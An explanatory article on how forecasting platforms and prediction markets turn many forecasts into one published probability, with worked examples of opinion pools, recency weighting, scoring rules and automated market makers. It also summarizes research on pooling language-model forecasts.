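# When a Published Forecast Reflects Its Aggregation Method Rather Than What Forecasters Believe

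## How a crowd's forecasts become one published number

A forecasting platform collects many people's judgements about a future event and publishes a single probability for it, such as a 10% chance that some AI system will pass a given test before the end of next year. The platform combines the forecasts or trades using a procedure called an aggregation rule, which itself affects the result, though people who quote the published number usually treat it as the view of forecasters in general.

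Suppose five forecasters study one AI question and arrive at probabilities of 2%, 5%, 10%, 40% and 90%. Without any of them changing their mind, the published figure can be anywhere from about 5% to 40%, depending on the rule used to combine their forecasts. It can be higher still in a market where the forecaster at 90% has most of the money. Later sections calculate the figure under each rule.

### Stating a probability or trading on it

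Platforms produce a published probability in one of two ways. On some, people state the probabilities they believe, and the platform combines them with a formula called an opinion pool, such as the mean or median. On others, people trade, and the platform publishes the resulting price as the probability. Markets set this price in different ways. An automated market maker is a program that always quotes a price and adjusts it by a fixed formula after each trade. Under trade-count pricing, the price rises by a set step with each purchase and falls by the same step with each sale. An order book lists traders' standing offers to buy and sell, and the platform derives a displayed price from them.

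People in a prediction market trade shares that pay 1 (a dollar, or a unit of play money) if an event happens and 0 if it does not. Somebody who puts the chance at 60% expects a share to return 0.60 on average, so they expect to gain by buying at 0.50 or selling at 0.70. This is why people often read the price as a probability, but a single trade is weaker evidence than that reading suggests. Kalshi's *How are prices determined?* explains that the US exchange pairs a buyer of Yes with a buyer of No whose payments add up to $1, such as 70 cents and 30 cents. If both traded to make a profit, an outsider can infer that one person puts the chance at 70% or more and another at 70% or less. Any price above 2 cents and below 90 cents would suit some pair of the five forecasters.

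Some aggregation rules average forecasters' log-odds, which gives a forecaster near 0% or 100% a strong influence on the average. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p/(1−p), so 10% is odds of 1 to 9 and 90% is 9 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. On the log-odds scale, 10% and 90% are equally far from 50% (−2.20 and +2.20), and steps near the ends are longer, so the step from 2% to 5% is more than seven times as long as the step from 40% to 43%.

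A move from 20 to 30 cents and a move from 70 to 80 cents are the same size in log-odds (0.54 each), because when a Yes share goes from 20 to 30 cents, the matching No share goes from 80 to 70. Kalshi, in a guide to reading its prices, wrongly describes the first move as a much larger shift in risk. The holder's percentage gain does differ, at 50% for the first move and 14% for the second.

### The rules on four platforms

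Metaculus, Manifold, Polymarket and Kalshi all publish probabilities on AI questions, and no two of them have quite the same rule.

Metaculus collects probabilities from its users, while the other platforms are markets. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* lists the question of when artificial general intelligence will arrive among the platform's most-cited. The headline figure, the Community Prediction, is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. In Metaculus' example, Alex forecasts 80%, Bailey 60% and Cedar 20%, which gives a Community Prediction of 60%. When Bailey withdraws, the figure falls to 50%, although Alex and Cedar have not changed their minds and neither is close to 50%.

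The plain median of the five forecasts is 10%. A strong enough weight on recent forecasts would raise the median to 40% if the forecasters at 40% and 90% were the last to update, or lower it to 5% if those at 2% and 5% were last. Metaculus excludes bots from its published figure by default, and hides the figure for a while after a question opens so that the earliest forecasts do not anchor later ones. Until November 2024, the site also had a "Metaculus Prediction", which weighted users by a model of their skill.

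On Manifold, users bet a play currency called mana, and anyone can open a question on any topic. The question's creator normally also resolves it, which means deciding whether the event happened. Manifold uses a hybrid rule that fills each trade against other users' standing offers first and sends the remainder to an automated market maker. According to Manifold's *Guide to Market Types*, the market maker for Yes/No questions has been a constant-function market maker since March 2022, meaning that it keeps a function of its share reserves constant as people trade. The creator picks the starting probability, so the percentage shown before anyone trades is one person's guess, even though it looks like any other market's percentage.

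Polymarket and Kalshi take real money and run order books. Their AI contracts include bets on which company will have the top-ranked model at the end of a month. Polymarket's displayed probability is the midpoint between the highest bid (the most anyone currently offers to pay) and the lowest ask (the least anyone will accept). With a bid of 34 cents and an ask of 40 cents, the site shows 37%, though nobody has offered to trade at 37 cents. If the spread between the bid and ask exceeds 10 cents, Polymarket shows the last traded price instead.

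That switch can raise the published probability when a buyer leaves. Suppose the bid is 34 cents, the ask is 40, and the last trade was at 40. The site shows the midpoint, 37%. If the buyer at 34 cents cancels and the next-best bid is 28, the spread grows to 12 cents, so the site uses the last trade and the published probability rises to 40%. The midpoint and the last trade can differ even when the switch isn't triggered. In the sample data of Polymarket's *Prices and Order Books*, an outcome has a midpoint of 0.085 and a last trade at 0.090.

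Kalshi also matches traders through an order book. It does not specify on its pricing page whether the displayed percentage is a midpoint or a last trade. In the example in Kalshi's *The Orderbook*, buyers bid 71 cents for 75,000 Yes contracts, while sellers ask 74 cents for 5,010. The midpoint would be 72.5 cents whatever the quantities. Pushing the price up by buying every contract at the lowest ask would take about $3,700. Pushing it down by clearing the highest bid would take $21,750, the price of 75,000 No contracts at 29 cents each. Liquidity, the amount of money it takes to move a price by a given amount, can thus be several times greater in one direction than in the other, and a reader who sees only the percentage cannot tell when it is.

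The visible orders in markets with thin order books also reflect only some traders' beliefs, because moderate beliefs often go unobserved, as Hassoun points out in a thesis on forecast aggregation. In Polymarket's example, a trader who puts the chance at 37% has no reason to buy at 40 cents or sell at 34, so their belief doesn't appear in the order book unless they post an offer of their own.

### Scoring a probability

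Checking published probabilities takes many questions and a scoring rule, which turns a probability and an outcome into a number. An obvious rule, which sets the score equal to the probability given to whatever happened, rewards exaggeration. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a fair die. Someone who knows that a six has a chance of 1 in 6 would average 0.72 with the honest forecast of 17% and 0.80 with a dishonest 5%. The logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is proper, meaning that people get their best expected score by stating what they believe. Under this rule, the honest forecast averages −0.45, against −0.54 for a forecast of 5% and −0.51 for 30%. All of Metaculus' scores build on the logarithmic one.

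The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0), averaged over questions. Lower is better, and a forecaster who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. This score is proper too. A forecaster who believes the probability is q and states p expects a score of q(1−p)² + (1−q)p², which rearranges to (p−q)² + q(1−q). Only the first term depends on p, and it is zero when p equals q, so stating q gives the best expected score. On questions that resolved in 2021, the Community Prediction had a Brier score of 0.108 and the skill-weighted Metaculus Prediction 0.107, by Metaculus' own count, so the more elaborate formula improved the score very little. Proper scoring gives each forecaster a reason to be honest, but it doesn't determine how the formula combines their answers.

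Two properties make for a good Brier score. A set of forecasts has calibration if events given probability p happen in a share p of cases: of the events at 70%, about 70% should happen. It has resolution to the extent that it separates events that happen from events that do not. (The word has nothing to do with question resolution, an unlucky overlap.) Grouping the questions by the figure they received makes the relation exact:

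Brier score = calibration error − resolution + b(1−b)

Here b is the share of all events that happened. The calibration error is the average squared difference between each group's forecast and the share of its events that happened. Resolution is the average squared difference between each group's share and b. The last term depends only on the events, so forecasters cannot affect it.

### Typical belief, information, calibration

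A published number can equal the crowd's typical belief, contain information about the event, or be calibrated, and it can have any one of these properties without the other two. Platforms tend not to separate them clearly. Manifold says its prices track participants' aggregate beliefs and, a sentence later, that they converge on the truth. Kalshi's *Price Graph* is more careful, describing the percentages as participants' "consensus beliefs" rather than "absolute probabilities." Metaculus emphasizes its calibration record.

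Suppose first that every forecaster has read the same excited article and answers 70% to all hundred questions. Any sensible pooling method gives 70%, which is exactly what the crowd believes. But that forecast is far from calibrated, and because it is the same for every question, it doesn't show which events are more likely than others.

Now suppose someone creates a hundred Manifold markets on a kind of event that they know happens about one time in five. They open every market at 20%, and nobody trades. These figures are perfectly calibrated but carry no information about any particular release, and the users who saw the markets without trading may all believe something else.

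Suppose a creator opens 100 markets at 40%. Most users think 10% would be right on every question but don't bother to trade. One employee of an AI company, with good sources and very little mana, buys Yes on twenty questions and raises each to 60%. Eighteen of those twenty events happen, and so do two of the other eighty. The prices match hardly anyone's belief and are badly calibrated at both levels, but they are still informative because they separate the events that happen from those that don't very well.

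| Published figures on the hundred questions | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on all | 0.250 | 0 | 0.410 |
| 20% on all | 0 | 0 | 0.160 |
| 60% on twenty, 40% on eighty | 0.131 | 0.123 | 0.168 |
| 90% on the same twenty, 2.5% on the same eighty | 0 | 0.123 | 0.038 |

By Brier score, the employee's prices are slightly worse than a flat 20% on every question. But a reader who knew the pattern could translate 60% into 90% and 40% into 2.5%, which gives the forecasts in the last row, by far the best of the four. Learning the pattern requires a set of similar questions that have already resolved, and no such set exists for a question such as when artificial general intelligence will arrive.

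A price is sometimes accurate because it departs from the typical belief. Suppose that, of the five forecasters, the one at 90% works at the company in question, has seen the release plan, and has more money than the other four together. That person buys until the price is close to 90%, which is the best available forecast even though the other four think it is far too high. But Kalshi itself warns that "whale traders", people with very large stakes, can move a price away from fair value. If the forecaster at 90% were rich and enthusiastic but had no inside information, the price would be the same and the other four would object just as strongly, but the price would reflect one person's hunch.

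## Opinion pools: one set of beliefs, several answers

The choice of formula can greatly change the result of an opinion pool. Four common formulas combine the five forecasts of 2%, 5%, 10%, 40% and 90% into four quite different answers.

The arithmetic mean of the forecasts, or linear pool, is 29.4%, and the median is 10%. The geometric mean of odds averages the forecasts on the log-odds scale and converts the result back to a probability. The five log-odds are −3.89, −2.94, −2.20, −0.41 and +2.20, and their average of −1.45 corresponds to 19.0%. Extremizing multiplies the pooled log-odds by a factor above 1, which pushes the probability away from 50%. A factor of 2 turns −1.45 into −2.90, or 5.2%.

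The formulas also react differently when a forecaster at one end of the range moves or leaves:

| Formula | All five | The 2% becomes 0.1% | The 90% leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 29.4% | 29.0% | 14.3% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 7.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 19.0% | 11.4% | 8.6% |
| The same, extremized by 2 | 5.2% | 1.6% | 0.9% |

Few people could say whether their probability for an unusual event is 2% or 0.1%, but changing one forecast from 2% to 0.1% lowers the geometric mean of odds from 19.0% to 11.4%. A single forecast of 0% would lower it to 0%. Anyone using this formula therefore needs to set a floor and a ceiling for forecasts, and the floor they choose becomes part of the aggregation rule.

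When a question has several possible answers, the medians may not add up to 100%, even if each forecaster's figures do. Suppose three forecasters consider which of three companies will release a model first. One gives the companies 60%, 30% and 10%, another gives 10%, 60% and 30%, and the last gives 30%, 10% and 60%. Each company's median is 30%, so the published figures add up to 90%. Using means instead would always give a total of 100%. Metaculus warns that the figures in its question groups need not sum to 100%.

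### When each formula gives the right answer

The mean is right if one of the five forecasters has the correct probability and nobody can tell which one. Each then has a one-in-five chance of being right, so the overall probability is the plain average. If some forecasters deserve more trust, the average should be weighted. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) defines a forecaster's weight as the degree to which the person combining the forecasts trusts them.

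The median suits a crowd in which extreme forecasts usually come from mistakes, such as misreading the question or slipping on the slider. The forecaster at 90% could move to 41% or to 99.9% and the median would stay at 10%. But a forecaster who has seen the company's release plan has no more effect on the median than one who made a typo.

The case for working in log-odds is that independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale. By Bayes' theorem, a person's odds after seeing evidence equal their prior odds multiplied by how many times as likely the evidence is if the event will happen as if it won't. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition.

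Suppose five forecasters start from 50%, and each sees a different clue that takes them to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Somebody who saw all five clues would have odds of (7/3)⁵, about 69 to 1, which is 98.6%. The mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds all give 70%, while extremizing by a factor of 5 gives 98.6%. But if all five forecasters saw the same clue, 70% is already right and extremizing makes it worse. Most crowds are somewhere in between, so the right factor depends on how much information the forecasters share, which can't be inferred from their forecasts alone.

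The right pooled forecast also depends on the forecasters' starting point. Suppose the five forecasters know that events of this kind happen 10% of the time, and each has a separate clue that raises their estimate to 20%. Each clue multiplies the odds by 9/4, so all five together would raise the odds from 1/9 to about 6.4, a probability of 87%. Extremizing the pooled 20% by a factor of 2 instead lowers it to 5.9%, because extremizing moves a forecast away from 50% rather than away from the 10% starting point. Some formulas estimate the starting point from the forecasts. One that Arieli and colleagues proposed in 2018 for pairs of forecasters uses the average of the two forecasts. If both are 20%, the estimated starting point is 20% and so is the result, so this formula would also miss the combined evidence.

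Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) review the research on extremizing in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*. Baron and colleagues (2014) gave two reasons for it. One is that forecasters have partly different information, as in the example with five clues. The other is that errors near the ends of the probability scale pull an average toward the middle. A forecaster who should say 98%, for example, can err upward by only two points but downward by many more.

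Forecasters may disagree because they have different evidence, which is a reason to extremize, or because their forecasts are noisy, which is a reason not to. *Regularized Aggregation of One-Off Probability Predictions* proposes a formula that measures the spread of the forecasts and treats any excess as noise. The formula had a better Brier score than simple averaging on forecasts from a four-year tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored.

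### Why the average of calibrated forecasts is miscalibrated

Ranjan and Gneiting showed in 2010 that a linear pool can need correction even when every forecaster in it is perfectly calibrated. For example, two analysts might answer yes/no questions on which both answers are equally likely. Each has a source who is right 70% of the time, and the sources' errors are independent. Each analyst forecasts 70% when their source says yes and 30% when the source says no, so each is calibrated.

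When both sources indicate yes, the event happens with probability 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 84.5%, but the mean of the two forecasts is 70%. So about 84% of events with a pooled forecast of 70% happen, as do about 16% of those with a pooled forecast of 30%. In this example, extremizing by a factor of 2 corrects both pooled forecasts exactly.

A short proof shows that the problem is general. Let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, let p₁ and p₂ be two calibrated forecasts, and let m be their mean. Calibration implies that, averaged over many questions, Y × p₁ equals p₁², and likewise for p₂. The average of Y × m is therefore the average of ½(p₁² + p₂²). If m were calibrated too, the average of Y × m would have to equal the average of m². But

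m² = ½(p₁² + p₂²) − ¼(p₁ − p₂)²

so the two averages differ by a quarter of the average squared disagreement. Unless the forecasters always agree, the linear pool is miscalibrated, and the sign of the gap means that its figures are on the whole too close to the overall average. A platform could recruit only calibrated forecasters, publish their mean, and still mislead a reader who took the mean at face value.

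The choice of formula has a modest effect on real questions. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* scores several formulas on the same 899 resolved questions. The mean had a Brier score of 0.138, the median 0.134 and the geometric mean of odds 0.130. Extremizing helped a little more, with a score of 0.127 for a mean extremized by a factor of 1.6 and 0.126 for a method Neyman proposed. A flat forecast of 36% on every question scored 0.230. Nearly all of the improvement over the flat forecast therefore came from using a crowd, and the choice of formula accounted for about 0.012.

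Metaculus said it also extremized its skill-weighted Metaculus Prediction, since retired, to compensate for systematic human biases. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* reports that this forecast had a Brier score of 0.122 over all questions and times, against 0.127 for the Community Prediction. The difference can be larger in particular categories, including AI.

### Weighting forecasts by age

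On the same 899 questions, giving more weight to recent forecasts, by the procedure Metaculus uses, improved the plain mean's score from 0.138 to 0.122, a larger change than any switch between unweighted formulas produced. Old forecasts may also misstate what people believe now, because forecasters may have changed their minds without updating their forecasts.

Metaculus numbers the standing forecasts from oldest to newest, starting at 1, and gives forecast number n a weight proportional to e^√n. The Community Prediction is the weighted median, the value with half of the weight on either side. With five forecasts, the weights from oldest to newest are 9%, 14%, 19%, 25% and 32%, so the newest two have 57% of the weight. With 100 forecasts, the newest 13 have just over half.

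This makes the published figure depend on the order in which people forecast. If the five forecasters updated in the order 90%, 40%, 10%, 5%, 2%, the Community Prediction is 5%. Metaculus also lets people "reaffirm" a forecast, which resubmits the same number with a new date. If the forecaster at 40% reaffirms, the figure rises to 10%. If the one at 90% then reaffirms too, it rises to 40%, although none of the five has changed their mind.

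In a crowd of hundreds, one person reaffirming a forecast barely moves the aggregate. But people on one side of a question may reaffirm their forecasts at around the same time, for example after an article that excites them without telling them anything new. This can move the aggregate, and a reader cannot tell that movement from a change of opinion.

### Letting the forecasts set the weights

Weights that depend only on the order of forecasts are the same in a quiet month as in a week of breaking news. Hassoun, MacKay and Powell (2025), in *Kairosis*, tried to improve on such weights by estimating when the crowd's opinion last shifted and discounting earlier forecasts.

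The method takes the forecasts in order of arrival and treats each position as a possible location of the latest shift. The prior probability of a shift between any two consecutive forecasts is 1 in 10. This prior makes the latest shift more likely to be recent, since an old shift is the latest only if no other followed it.

For each possible location, the method then sorts the forecasts before it and the forecasts after it into five equal-width bins (0–20%, 20–40% and so on). It calculates how probable the counts in the bins would be if the forecasts on the two sides came from separate distributions. This probability is high when the forecasts on each side cluster in a few bins, whether or not these are the same bins. The method multiplies it by the probability initially assumed for that location, then rescales the results to sum to 1. This gives the probability that the latest shift happened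 at each location. A forecast's weight is the probability that the latest shift came before it, and the published figure is the weighted median of the original forecasts.

Hassoun works through a simulated question with three candidate moments for a shift, which get probabilities of 0.5%, 95.9% and 3.7%. Forecasts made between the first and second moments have a weight of about 0.005, those between the second and third 0.963, and later ones 1. The rule therefore nearly discards forecasts made before a clear shift. If there is no clear shift, the weights decline smoothly with age.

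A real example is the Metaculus question of whether Donald Trump would be president in 2019, as it stood in October 2017. In early August, a burst of forecasts came in higher than the earlier ones. The method gives forecasts after that point weights between 0.8 and 1, and earlier ones less than 0.25. The burst coincided with the Trump campaign handing documents to a Senate committee investigating Russian interference, but the data can't confirm that this news caused it.

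The team tested the method on 650 Metaculus questions, which were open for 145 days and drew 893 forecasts on average. They calculated each pooled figure at three evenly spaced moments in a question's life and averaged the Brier scores:

| Weighting | Weighted median | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.143 | 0.147 |
| Kairosis | 0.137 | 0.140 |
| Only the latest 20% of forecasts | 0.143 | 0.144 |
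| Exponential decay with age | 0.151 | 0.149 |

The Kairosis median was the only pool to beat the equally weighted median on all four of the team's skill measures. The gain was small, at 0.006, and the results hardly changed over a wide range of settings.

Exponential decay scored worse than no weighting, even though recency weights helped on the 899 questions. This is probably because the decay was very steep. A forecast 50 places behind the newest got about 0.5% of the newest one's weight, whereas it would get 43% under Metaculus' formula with 893 standing forecasts. The test did not include Metaculus' formula, so it doesn't show whether the site would gain by switching to Kairosis.

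No weighting scheme can supply information the crowd lacks. Hassoun shows four questions on which the method correctly tracked the crowd as it moved toward the wrong answer.

### Pools of language models

Researchers have recently compared pooling formulas on forecasts by language models, and the ranking of the formulas did not carry over from human crowds.

Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models for probabilities on Manifold questions, without letting them search the internet. Models may have seen the answers to older questions in training, so the main comparison uses 94 questions that resolved after September 1, 2025, later than any model's training data. Ten of the models were commercial ones from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and five were small enough to run on a local computer. The Brier scores were:

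| Formula | Ten commercial models | Five small models |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.312 | 0.340 |
| Median | 0.343 | 0.354 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.360 | 0.378 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.378 | 0.368 |

Switching formulas changed the commercial models' score by up to 0.066, more than five times the spread on the 899 questions. The order of the first three formulas is also reversed, with the mean best and the geometric mean of odds worst. This is probably because the models knew almost nothing about these questions but often gave confident answers. Every score in the table is worse than the 0.25 that anyone gets by answering 50% to everything. The mean of a scattered set of forecasts usually lies nearer 50% than the alternatives, so it hurt the score least. Working in log-odds helps when confident forecasters have good reason for their confidence, which these models did not.

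(The harmonic mean, the reciprocal of the average reciprocal, is a poor rule for probabilities in any case. It gives 6% for the five forecasters. If the question asks instead whether the event will *not* happen, the same people's answers pool to 34%, which implies 66% for the event.)

Douven also trained two formulas on 160 earlier questions and tested them on the 94. A logistic regression, which assigns each model a weight, scored 0.241 with all 15 models, and a small neural network scored 0.264, compared with 0.313 for the mean. These are large improvements, but they brought the pool only to about the level of a coin flip. The regression gave nine of the 15 models negative weights, so a higher forecast from one of them lowered the pooled forecast. A formula with just two models, which applied a logistic function to Gemini Pro's forecast minus Claude Haiku's, scored 0.243. Its output always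 falls between 27% and 73%, so at least part of its advantage may come from staying near 50%.

Peng and colleagues used better-informed forecasts. Their data come from ForecastBench, a benchmark that collects unresolved questions from markets, forecasting platforms and public datasets and scores models once the answers are in. They formed 1,121 pairs out of 70 model forecasters and asked how often a pair did at least as well as both of its members:

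| Formula | Pairs at least as good as both members | Pairs at least as good as the best model in their group |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool with learned weights | 95.7% | 28.1% |
| Log-odds pool with learned weights | 91.2% | 7.5% |
| Mean | 65.7% | 6.2% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 61.5% | 4.6% |

The best model in a group was never part of the pair, so the right-hand column counts cases in which two weaker forecasters caught up with a stronger one. With learned weights, the share of pairs that did at least as well as both members was about 30 percentage points higher, whether the pool worked in probabilities or log-odds. In the right-hand column, learned weights made a large difference only in the linear pool. The learned linear weights need not add up to 1, so they can also scale all the forecasts up or down. The team ran a control experiment and concluded that rescaling individual models'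 forecasts could not generally explain the gains.

Combining several forecasts from one system also requires choosing an aggregation method. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting program, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, that runs several copies of a language model on each question. When another model read all the forecasts and produced a final one, it did substantially worse than the simple mean because it put too much emphasis on outliers. A supervisor model worked better when it was told to find points of disagreement and search for facts that might settle them.

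The Bridgewater team also found that language models hedge, giving perhaps 60% to events that should get 85%. Their system's last step is Platt scaling, which is extremizing with an extra shift: it multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another, both fitted to questions that have already resolved. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus analyses, estimates that Platt scaling improves bots' Brier scores on yes/no questions by 0.016.

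A correction of this size can change the outcome of a comparison. The Metaculus synthesis describes a test by Phan and colleagues on 177 Metaculus questions, in which a language model scored 0.0934 and the human crowd scored 0.0952. Before Platt scaling, the model scored 0.0999, so it beat the crowd only after a correction that nobody had applied to the crowd.

Forecasters can also set the weights. In the system that Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026) describe in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, each model states a probability and a stake, and the pool uses the stakes as weights. Its accuracy matched that of pools whose weights a central program had learned. The system partly resembles a market, and some markets act as pools weighted by money.

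### Recomputing the figure

The great advantage of an opinion pool is that the platform records each forecast and its time, then uses a formula to calculate the published figure from them. Anyone with the records can calculate what another rule would have given, which is how Hassoun and colleagues could test a new rule on old questions. An order book, by contrast, doesn't record the belief of a trader who thinks 37% is right and makes no offer, so a recalculation can't include it.

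Recomputing also shows when the choice of average is unimportant. If the five forecasters had said 8%, 9%, 10%, 11% and 12%, the mean and the median would both be 10% and the geometric mean of odds 9.9%. But extremizing by 2 would still give 1.2%. So when forecasters agree closely, it matters little which average the platform uses, but a reader still needs to know whether it extremizes.

Most readers see only the headline figure, not the forecasts behind it. The recorded forecasts can also differ from what people believed. Hassoun points out that a proper score stops rewarding honesty if, for instance, only the overall winner gets a prize, because an exaggerated forecast may then have a better chance of coming first.

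Metaculus also shows forecasters the Community Prediction once a question has been open for a while, unless they choose to hide it. Some of them probably move their forecasts toward it. Those forecasts are then already influenced by the weighted median, and recomputing the aggregate with a different formula cannot remove that influence.

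## Automated market makers: what the formula adds to the price

Forecasters trade with an automated market maker (AMM) instead of stating probabilities as they would for an opinion pool. The published probability is the latest price, which depends on their trades and on the formula and settings the operator chose before the first trade.

### From the logarithmic score to a market

An ordinary trade needs two people who disagree. In *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003), the economist Robin Hanson describes a question on which one person is informed and everyone else knows they are not. No sensible person will bet against the informed one, so no trade reveals the information. An operator could obtain it with a proper scoring rule, which pays that person for an honest probability. But paying ten people this way produces ten probabilities, and the operator needs an opinion pool to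 combine them.

Hanson's solution is for people to take turns with a single scoring rule. There is always a current probability, and anyone may replace it with their own. The person who does so receives the score of the new probability minus the score of the old one. With the logarithmic score, multiplied by a constant b that sets the stakes, somebody who moves the probability from p₀ to p₁ receives

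b ln(p₁/p₀) if the event happens, and

b ln((1−p₁)/(1−p₀)) if it does not.

One of these is always a loss. The person has no control over p₀, so after the subtraction they still earn the most on average by setting p₁ to what they believe. This is the logarithmic market scoring rule, or LMSR.

The same arrangement works as a market in shares. Suppose b is 100 and somebody moves the probability from 50% to 90%. They gain 58.8 if the event happens and lose 160.9 if it doesn't, which is exactly the position of a person who paid 160.9 for 219.7 Yes shares. In general, moving the price up from p₀ to p₁ costs

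b ln((1−p₀)/(1−p₁))

and the buyer gets b shares for each unit by which the log-odds rise. So if the market starts at 50% and people have bought q more Yes shares than No shares, the log-odds of the price are q/b, and the price is e^(q/b)/(1+e^(q/b)).

Economists usually write the rule as a cost function, C(q) = b ln(1+e^(q/b)). A trader pays the change in C that the trade causes, and the price is the slope of C. Cummings, Pennock and Wortman Vaughan (2016), in *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets*, replace q with q + a, where the constant a sets the starting price. To start at 10% with b = 100, the operator sets a to −219.7, as if someone had already sold 219.7 Yes shares.

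The cost of moving the price depends heavily on its starting point and direction. With b = 100, raising it from 80% to 90% costs 69.3, but raising it from 10% to 20% costs only 11.8. The 11.8 buys 81.1 shares, which pay out 8.1 on average if 10% was the right probability. Someone who wants to double the published probability of an unlikely event can therefore expect to lose only 3.7, unless other traders push the price back and the person keeps buying.

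The operator can lose money too, but only up to a limit. Each person's payment subtracts the score of the probability they replaced, so when the operator adds up the payments, all the scores cancel except the first and last. A thousand trades therefore cost the operator no more than a single trade between the same starting and final prices. If a market starts at 50%, the operator loses the most when the price approaches 100% for the outcome that happens. That loss is b ln 2, or 69.3 when b is 100. If the market starts at 10%, the worst case rises to 230, because the event may still happen.

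Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, shows that an operator can keep the expected loss low by starting the market at their own belief. For an operator who puts the probability at 10%, the expected loss is then at most 32.5, which in effect pays for the information that traders bring.

### The constant-product rule

Most of Manifold's markets use another formula. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) describes its basic version, the constant-product rule. The AMM holds a pool of y Yes shares and n No shares, and its price for Yes is n/(n+y). When a trader spends x on Yes, the AMM adds x Yes shares and x No shares to the pool, since a Yes share and a No share are together always worth 1. It then gives the trader Yes shares from the pool until the product of the two reserves returns to its value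 before the trade.

For example, a trader spends 100 on Yes in a pool of 100 Yes and 100 No shares. The pool briefly holds 200 of each. To restore the product of 10,000, it must keep 50 Yes shares and 200 No shares, so the trader gets the other 150 Yes shares. The price of Yes is now 200/250, or 80%.

Moving the price up costs k(√o₁ − √o₀), where o₀ and o₁ are the odds before and after the trade and k is √(yn), which is 100 in this pool. As with LMSR, the price can never reach 100% under this rule, however much anyone spends.

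The constant-product rule works poorly for a question that should start far from 50%. To start at 10% with 100 mana, a creator would get 100 Yes and 100 No shares but could put only 11.1 of the No shares into the pool, leaving 88.9 unused. A 10-mana bet on Yes would then move the price from 10% to 28.6%. Manifold avoids this by holding yᵖn¹⁻ᵖ constant instead of yn. The price becomes pn/(pn + (1−p)y), which equals p when the reserves are equal, so the creator can set p to 0.1 and put all 200 shares into the pool. At p = 0.5, the formula is equivalent to the constant-product rule.

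Under Manifold's version, the same bet of 10 takes the price from 10% to 22.4%. That is lower than 28.6%, but still more than double the starting probability. In a market that started at 50% with the same pool, the bet would take the price only to 54.8%.

### One bettor, two published probabilities

LMSR with b = 100 and a constant-product pool of 100 Yes and 100 No shares have the same depth at 50%: the first share anyone buys raises the price by a quarter of a cent. Small bets therefore have nearly the same effect under both formulas, but large ones do not:

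| Amount spent on Yes, starting at 50% | LMSR, b = 100 | Constant product, 100 Yes and 100 No |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54.8% | 54.8% |
| 100 | 81.6% | 80.0% |
| 300 | 97.5% | 94.1% |
| 1,000 | 99.998% | 99.2% |

If the bettor is almost sure that an AI company will release a model this month and has 300 to spend, the LMSR market would show a 2.5% chance of no release, and the constant-product market would show 5.9%. The bettor's belief and budget are the same in both markets, so the whole difference comes from the formula.

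The gap widens near 0% and 100%. Pushing the price from 50% to 99% costs 391 under LMSR and 895 under the constant-product rule. So even if every trader believes the probability is 99%, a constant-product market can remain at 94% because traders don't have enough money to move it further, and a reader may mistake the five-point shortfall for doubt.

### What the operator decides before anyone trades

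The operator or the question's creator chooses the starting price, which still influences the published figure after trading begins. In an LMSR market with b = 100, a net purchase of 50 Yes shares raises the price to 62.2% if it started at 50%, but to 15.5% if it started at 10%. Traders buy more of a share that seems too cheap, and enough such trading removes the influence of the starting price, but three small trades are not enough.

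Another choice is liquidity, which is b under LMSR and the size of the pool under the constant-product rule. A bet of 300 moves the probability from 50% to 98.0% in a pool of 50 Yes and 50 No shares, but only to 62.8% in a pool of 1,000 of each. Manifold has described the funding of its pools as a true subsidy and not a bet, with 100 mana buying 100 Yes and 100 No shares for others to trade against. According to Manifold's *What is the liquidity pool*, anybody can add more, and a market's liquidity also grows as more users trade on it. The same bet can therefore move the published probability a lot in a question's first week and very little a few months later.

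The operator also chooses the formula itself, and there are many to choose from. Manifold's first one, which Grugett, in *A brief technical overview of Manifold Markets' Dynamic Parimutuel (DPM) betting system*, explains, set the probability at Y²/(Y²+N²), where Y and N are the numbers of Yes and No shares that people held. With 200 Yes and 100 No shares outstanding, this gives 80%. LMSR with b = 100 would give 73.1% for the same holdings, and a constant-product market that began with 100 shares of each kind would give 72.4%. (The shares were not quite the same thing, since winners under the old system divided up a pool instead of receiving 1 per share.)

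Simple requirements, such as a price that stays between 0 and 1 and rises when people buy, do not determine a single pricing formula. In a discussion of the forum post *designing prediction markets*, a commenter suggested that n²/(n²+y²) would meet the post's requirements as well as n/(n+y) does. For a pool with 100 No shares (n) and 50 Yes shares (y), the first formula gives 80% and the second gives 67%.

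### The last trader sets the price

Suppose the five forecasters, whose probabilities are 2%, 5%, 10%, 40% and 90%, each trade once in a market that uses the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR). Each wants only the highest average profit, has plenty of money, and ignores what the others do. Because the rule rewards honest reports, each expects to profit most by moving the price to their own probability. The published probability ends at 2% if they trade in order from highest to lowest, and at 90% if they trade in the opposite order.

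The first four forecasters have no effect on the final price. If the five arrive in random order, each is last one time in five, so the average final price over many markets would be 29.4%, the mean of the forecasts. But the price in any single market reflects only the last forecaster's belief. The constant-product rule gives the same result, because there too a person with enough money profits most by trading until the price matches their belief.

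The price also depends on how much money traders have. With b = 100, the forecaster who believes 90% needs 228 to raise the price from 2% to 90%. With only 20, they can raise it to 19.8%, a probability none of the five believes. Risk-averse traders also stop buying or selling before the price reaches their own belief.

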